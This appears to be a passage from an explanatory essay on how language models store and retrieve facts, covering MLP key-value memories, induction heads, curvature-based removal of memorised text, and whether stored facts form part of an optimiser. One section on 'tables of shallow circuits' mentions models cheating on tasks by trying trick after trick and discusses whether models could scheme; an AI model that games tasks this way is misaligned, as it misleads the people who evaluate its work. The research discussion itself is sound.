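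Two results counted against the simplest explanation, which was that each neuron recognises several athletes directly, much as in the two-fact example, and that the right sport gets the most support overall. If that were so, the five layers should work independently, but performance dropped when the researchers blocked the connections between them. The same neurons should also supply every fact about an athlete, but when the researchers tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, mostly different neurons mattered for each.

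Another explanation, which the team called "hash and lookup", addresses a problem with sharing neurons. A basketball neuron that responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan will also respond to Michael Duncan, Tim Jordan or both. The early layers might prevent this by scrambling each full name into a distinct pattern, which later layers could look up. If the early layers only scrambled names, a probe could not predict the sport better than chance until the lookup began. But the probe's accuracy started at about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers did make names with shared parts less alike, so the explanation may be partly right.

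One neuron was easier to understand. It responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, and removing it made the model noticeably worse at recognising baseball players. But it also responded to the heading "External Links" in Wikipedia articles.

The team thought it had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the layers. The study still shows that recall can take several layers, with intermediate results, without any sign of a search. Nobody has traced the whole circuit, so the case for calling it a memory rests partly on the fact that a person's name gives few clues to their sport.

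### Revisions to the key-value account

Later research has kept the idea of keys and values but moved further away from the idea that each neuron stores one fact. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares a layer's own keys and values with the features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into simpler parts. As its title indicates, the extra network adds little interpretability. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) distinguishes two operations that an MLP layer can perform on the same word: combining features already present and recalling facts associated with them. So a single layer may be only partly a memory.

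Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, argue that a neuron for each fact would waste too much space, because language models store facts at close to the best rate that information theory allows. They designed an MLP that spreads its facts over all its neurons and matches this rate. With W parameters it can hold a number of facts proportional to:

W ÷ log W

Packing facts together makes them interfere with each other. Suppose Michael Jordan's name also slightly activates the neuron for Brett, so that basketball scores 1 and baseball scores 0.3. The answer is still right, with a margin of 0.7. Garcia and colleagues found that a transformer could not reliably use a memory whose margins were barely above zero, because attention passes on an imperfect copy of the key.

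They also proved that any MLP can be rewritten exactly as a memory, given a sufficiently varied set of example inputs. Its output for a new input is then a sum of its outputs for the examples, weighted by a measure of similarity. Because this also holds for an MLP that adds numbers and for one with random weights, it doesn't show that every MLP circuit is a memory. Similarly, the energy function of attention doesn't show that every attention layer is an optimiser.

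The design can be used to edit the facts a transformer stores, though. In a proof of concept, Garcia and colleagues did this by replacing the transformer's MLP with a new one. Their edits were almost perfect, whereas earlier methods' scores fell to about 30% when they changed a tenth of the facts.

### Induction heads

A model can also use associations that appear only in its prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, an induction head makes "sat" a more likely prediction.

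The circuit needs heads in two different layers. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The induction head then looks for a position whose copied information matches the current token, and copies the token at that position into the prediction. Take the sequence "red 5 blue 8 red":

| Position | Token | Copied from the position before | Matches the current token, "red"? |
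|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | Nothing | No |
| 2 | 5 | red | Yes |
| 3 | blue | 5 | No |
| 4 | 8 | blue | No |
| 5 | red | 8 | No |

The induction head attends to position 2 and predicts 5. Attention scores each position by whether "red" came just before it, not by whether the token there would be a good prediction. If the prompt had "banana" in place of the 5, the match would be the same and the head would promote "banana". If "red" had two different continuations, as in "red 5 red 8 red", the head would promote both and have no goal by which to choose between them.

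Olsson and colleagues stress that an induction head's rule works for any tokens, including random sequences the model has never seen, so it is not a memorised table. The weights store a procedure that the head applies to the tokens in the prompt. An induction head is therefore closer to a direct computation than to the memory for George Brett.

Language models depend heavily on these heads to use context. Olsson and colleagues found that the heads form early in training, at the same time as models suddenly get better at using context. Removing the heads greatly reduced this ability in small models without MLP layers, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from three models that were learning artificial sequences from their prompts. The models with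 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so it had some other method too. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

The circuit is also simple to learn. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a simplified transformer moves its weights within only 19 dimensions. In the paper's experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time it took to appear grew with the square of the prompt's length.

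Some safety researchers had suspected that in-context learning came from a mesa-optimiser. Olsson and colleagues reported that they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers". This is weak evidence against the idea, because their experiments were not designed to find one. Also, von Oswald and colleagues later trained transformers on number sequences, and induction heads could not fully explain what those transformers did. But Olsson and colleagues' work does show that a network can learn from its prompt without an optimiser.

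### Separating memory from computation

If memory and computation use different weights, researchers could remove one and see what remains. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, using curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises as its weights move in a given direction. A memorised passage is fragile, so its curvature is high in some direction. But that direction is different for each passage, and moving the weights along it hardly affects the other passages.

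Suppose there are 1,000 passages. A direction used for all of them might have a curvature of 1 for each, averaging 1. A direction used for only one memorised passage might have a curvature of 50 for that passage and 0 for the rest, averaging 0.05. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memorised passages and preserve shared abilities.

Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and removed low-curvature directions from the MLPs in three of its later layers. Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly. Afterwards it could recite 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the edit, the figure fell to 16.1%. A rival method that learns from examples of what to forget left it at 60%. The edited model was somewhat worse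 at predicting ordinary text, and its other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model might have memorised many sums, or it might calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which, and either explanation would fit some of the research on arithmetic heuristics and helices.

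The method therefore separates widely shared weights from narrowly used ones, which doesn't quite match the distinction between computation and memory. After the edit, the model mostly retained common facts, such as the largest city in a country, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. A search that a model used only for rare puzzles might likewise look like memorised text and be removed with it.

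Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found further limits to using curvature to separate memorised material from the rest. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, which it could only memorise. Keeping about 45 high-curvature directions in the first layer preserved nearly all its accuracy on photographs but less than 30% on the noise. In the last layer, they could not separate the two kinds of image at all. When the memorised material was mislabelled photographs, separation across the whole network worked only if they measured curvature on correctly labelled ones.

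In the same paper, small transformers first learned to solve new regression problems from examples in the prompt, a form of in-context learning, then got worse at this as they memorised the problems in their training data. Removing low-curvature directions from one MLP layer recovered about half of the lost ability. The models apparently still contained a general procedure, which might be a form of optimisation, alongside the memorised problems.

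It is less clear where a language model stores memorised text. Merullo and colleagues edited late layers, but Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues found in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) that the lower layers of Pythia models were the most involved. Both groups could remove memorised text by changing a small set of parameters.

Engineers can also build the separation in from the start. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds a module called Engram to language models. Engram uses the last few tokens as an address in a large table, and the model then scales the retrieved entry by how well it suits the context. We know that Engram serves as memory because people designed it to, just as we know that MesaNet performs optimisation.

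The models in this study use only some of their parameters for each token. They performed best when about 20% to 25% of the rest went to the table, and worse when the table took much more. A version with 27 billion parameters scored 3.4 points higher on a test of knowledge and 5.0 points higher on a test of reasoning than a model of the same size that used the same amount of computation. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain in reasoning to the early layers no longer having to recognise familiar names and phrases. This fits the finding that Pythia used several early layers to look up an athlete.

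### Language models as tables of shallow circuits

One proposal extends the idea of a lookup table to entire language models. The table's entries are shallow circuits rather than answers. Each circuit does a small amount of work, and the input determines which ones become active. The proposal was meant to explain why current models can be so capable without behaving like relentless optimisers. When a model cheats on a task, for example, it often seems to try one trick after another instead of following a long plan.

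The proposal is optimistic for safety because, if no circuit is deep enough to scheme, developers could make a model safe by strengthening good circuits and weakening bad ones. It includes a very speculative guess that a model with a trillion parameters has fewer than 10<sup>15</sup> circuits, and that thorough training could check nearly all of them.

Much of the argument depends on how little information passes from one step to the next. A model writes one token per forward pass, and a token carries only about 10 bits, by the estimate in the discussion beneath the essay. Commenters objected that attention also gives later passes access to the internal activations of earlier ones. In GPT-3, each layer holds 12,288 numbers for every token. A decision the model makes in an early layer is available to higher layers at every later token, even if it never appears in the text. The number of layers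 limits how often this can happen within a pass, but the model still has much more than one token of working memory.

Commenters also pointed out that shallow steps can add up to reasoning, just as computers are built from logic gates, the shallowest possible circuits. A model could write down one way to pay 6, count the coins in the next pass, try another payment and then keep the better one. Together these steps would be a search, even though each might come from a shallow circuit. The author acknowledged that long written reasoning complicates the question. Combining steps also weakens the safety argument, because checking each circuit alone would not show what the circuits do together, and 10<sup>15</sup> circuits form about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> pairs.

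*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) predicts that a language model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. For example, slightly changing the rules of chess should hurt a model's play more than a person's. The prediction is hard to test without a measure of similarity. Even if it is right, it wouldn't show what the circuits do, because a search that can generate only familiar candidates would fail on unfamiliar tasks just as a lookup table would.

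Models do more than return stored answers. *against llm reductionism* argues that calling them "just" lookup tables wrongly implies that they can't generalise, since there is evidence that they can learn general algorithms. Induction heads are a small example of such an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues, who searched models for memorised material, also regard models' success on new problems near the limits of human ability as strong evidence that memorisation is not a full explanation.

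### When a planner uses a stored fact

A memory that is not an optimiser could still be part of one. Under the strictest criterion, whether it is part of one depends on what the retrieved fact does in the search. If a network looks up which coins a country uses before it starts to consider payments, the lookup only supplies the search's input, like the circuit that reads the total.

Now suppose the network pays 6 by dynamic programming, but looks up the smallest number of coins for each remaining total in a stored table instead of calculating it. The lookup helps score the candidates, so it is part of the search. Researchers could check this with activation patching. If they changed the retrieved number for 3 from 1 to 4, the network should switch from 3+3 to a payment such as 4+1+1.

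A memory can also supply candidates for the model to compare. For the carrot couplet, it might supply both "rabbit" and "habit".

A model may use the same fact as input to one plan, to score another and to answer a trivia question. To count the fact as part of an optimiser, researchers would need to show that a search actually retrieves it to propose or compare candidates. Showing that some plan could use it is not enough, since that is true of almost everything a model knows. Much memorised text seems unlikely to be retrieved in this way. OLMo could lose most of its historical quotations and still reason about as well as before, so the weights that stored them are hard to describe as parts of a planner.
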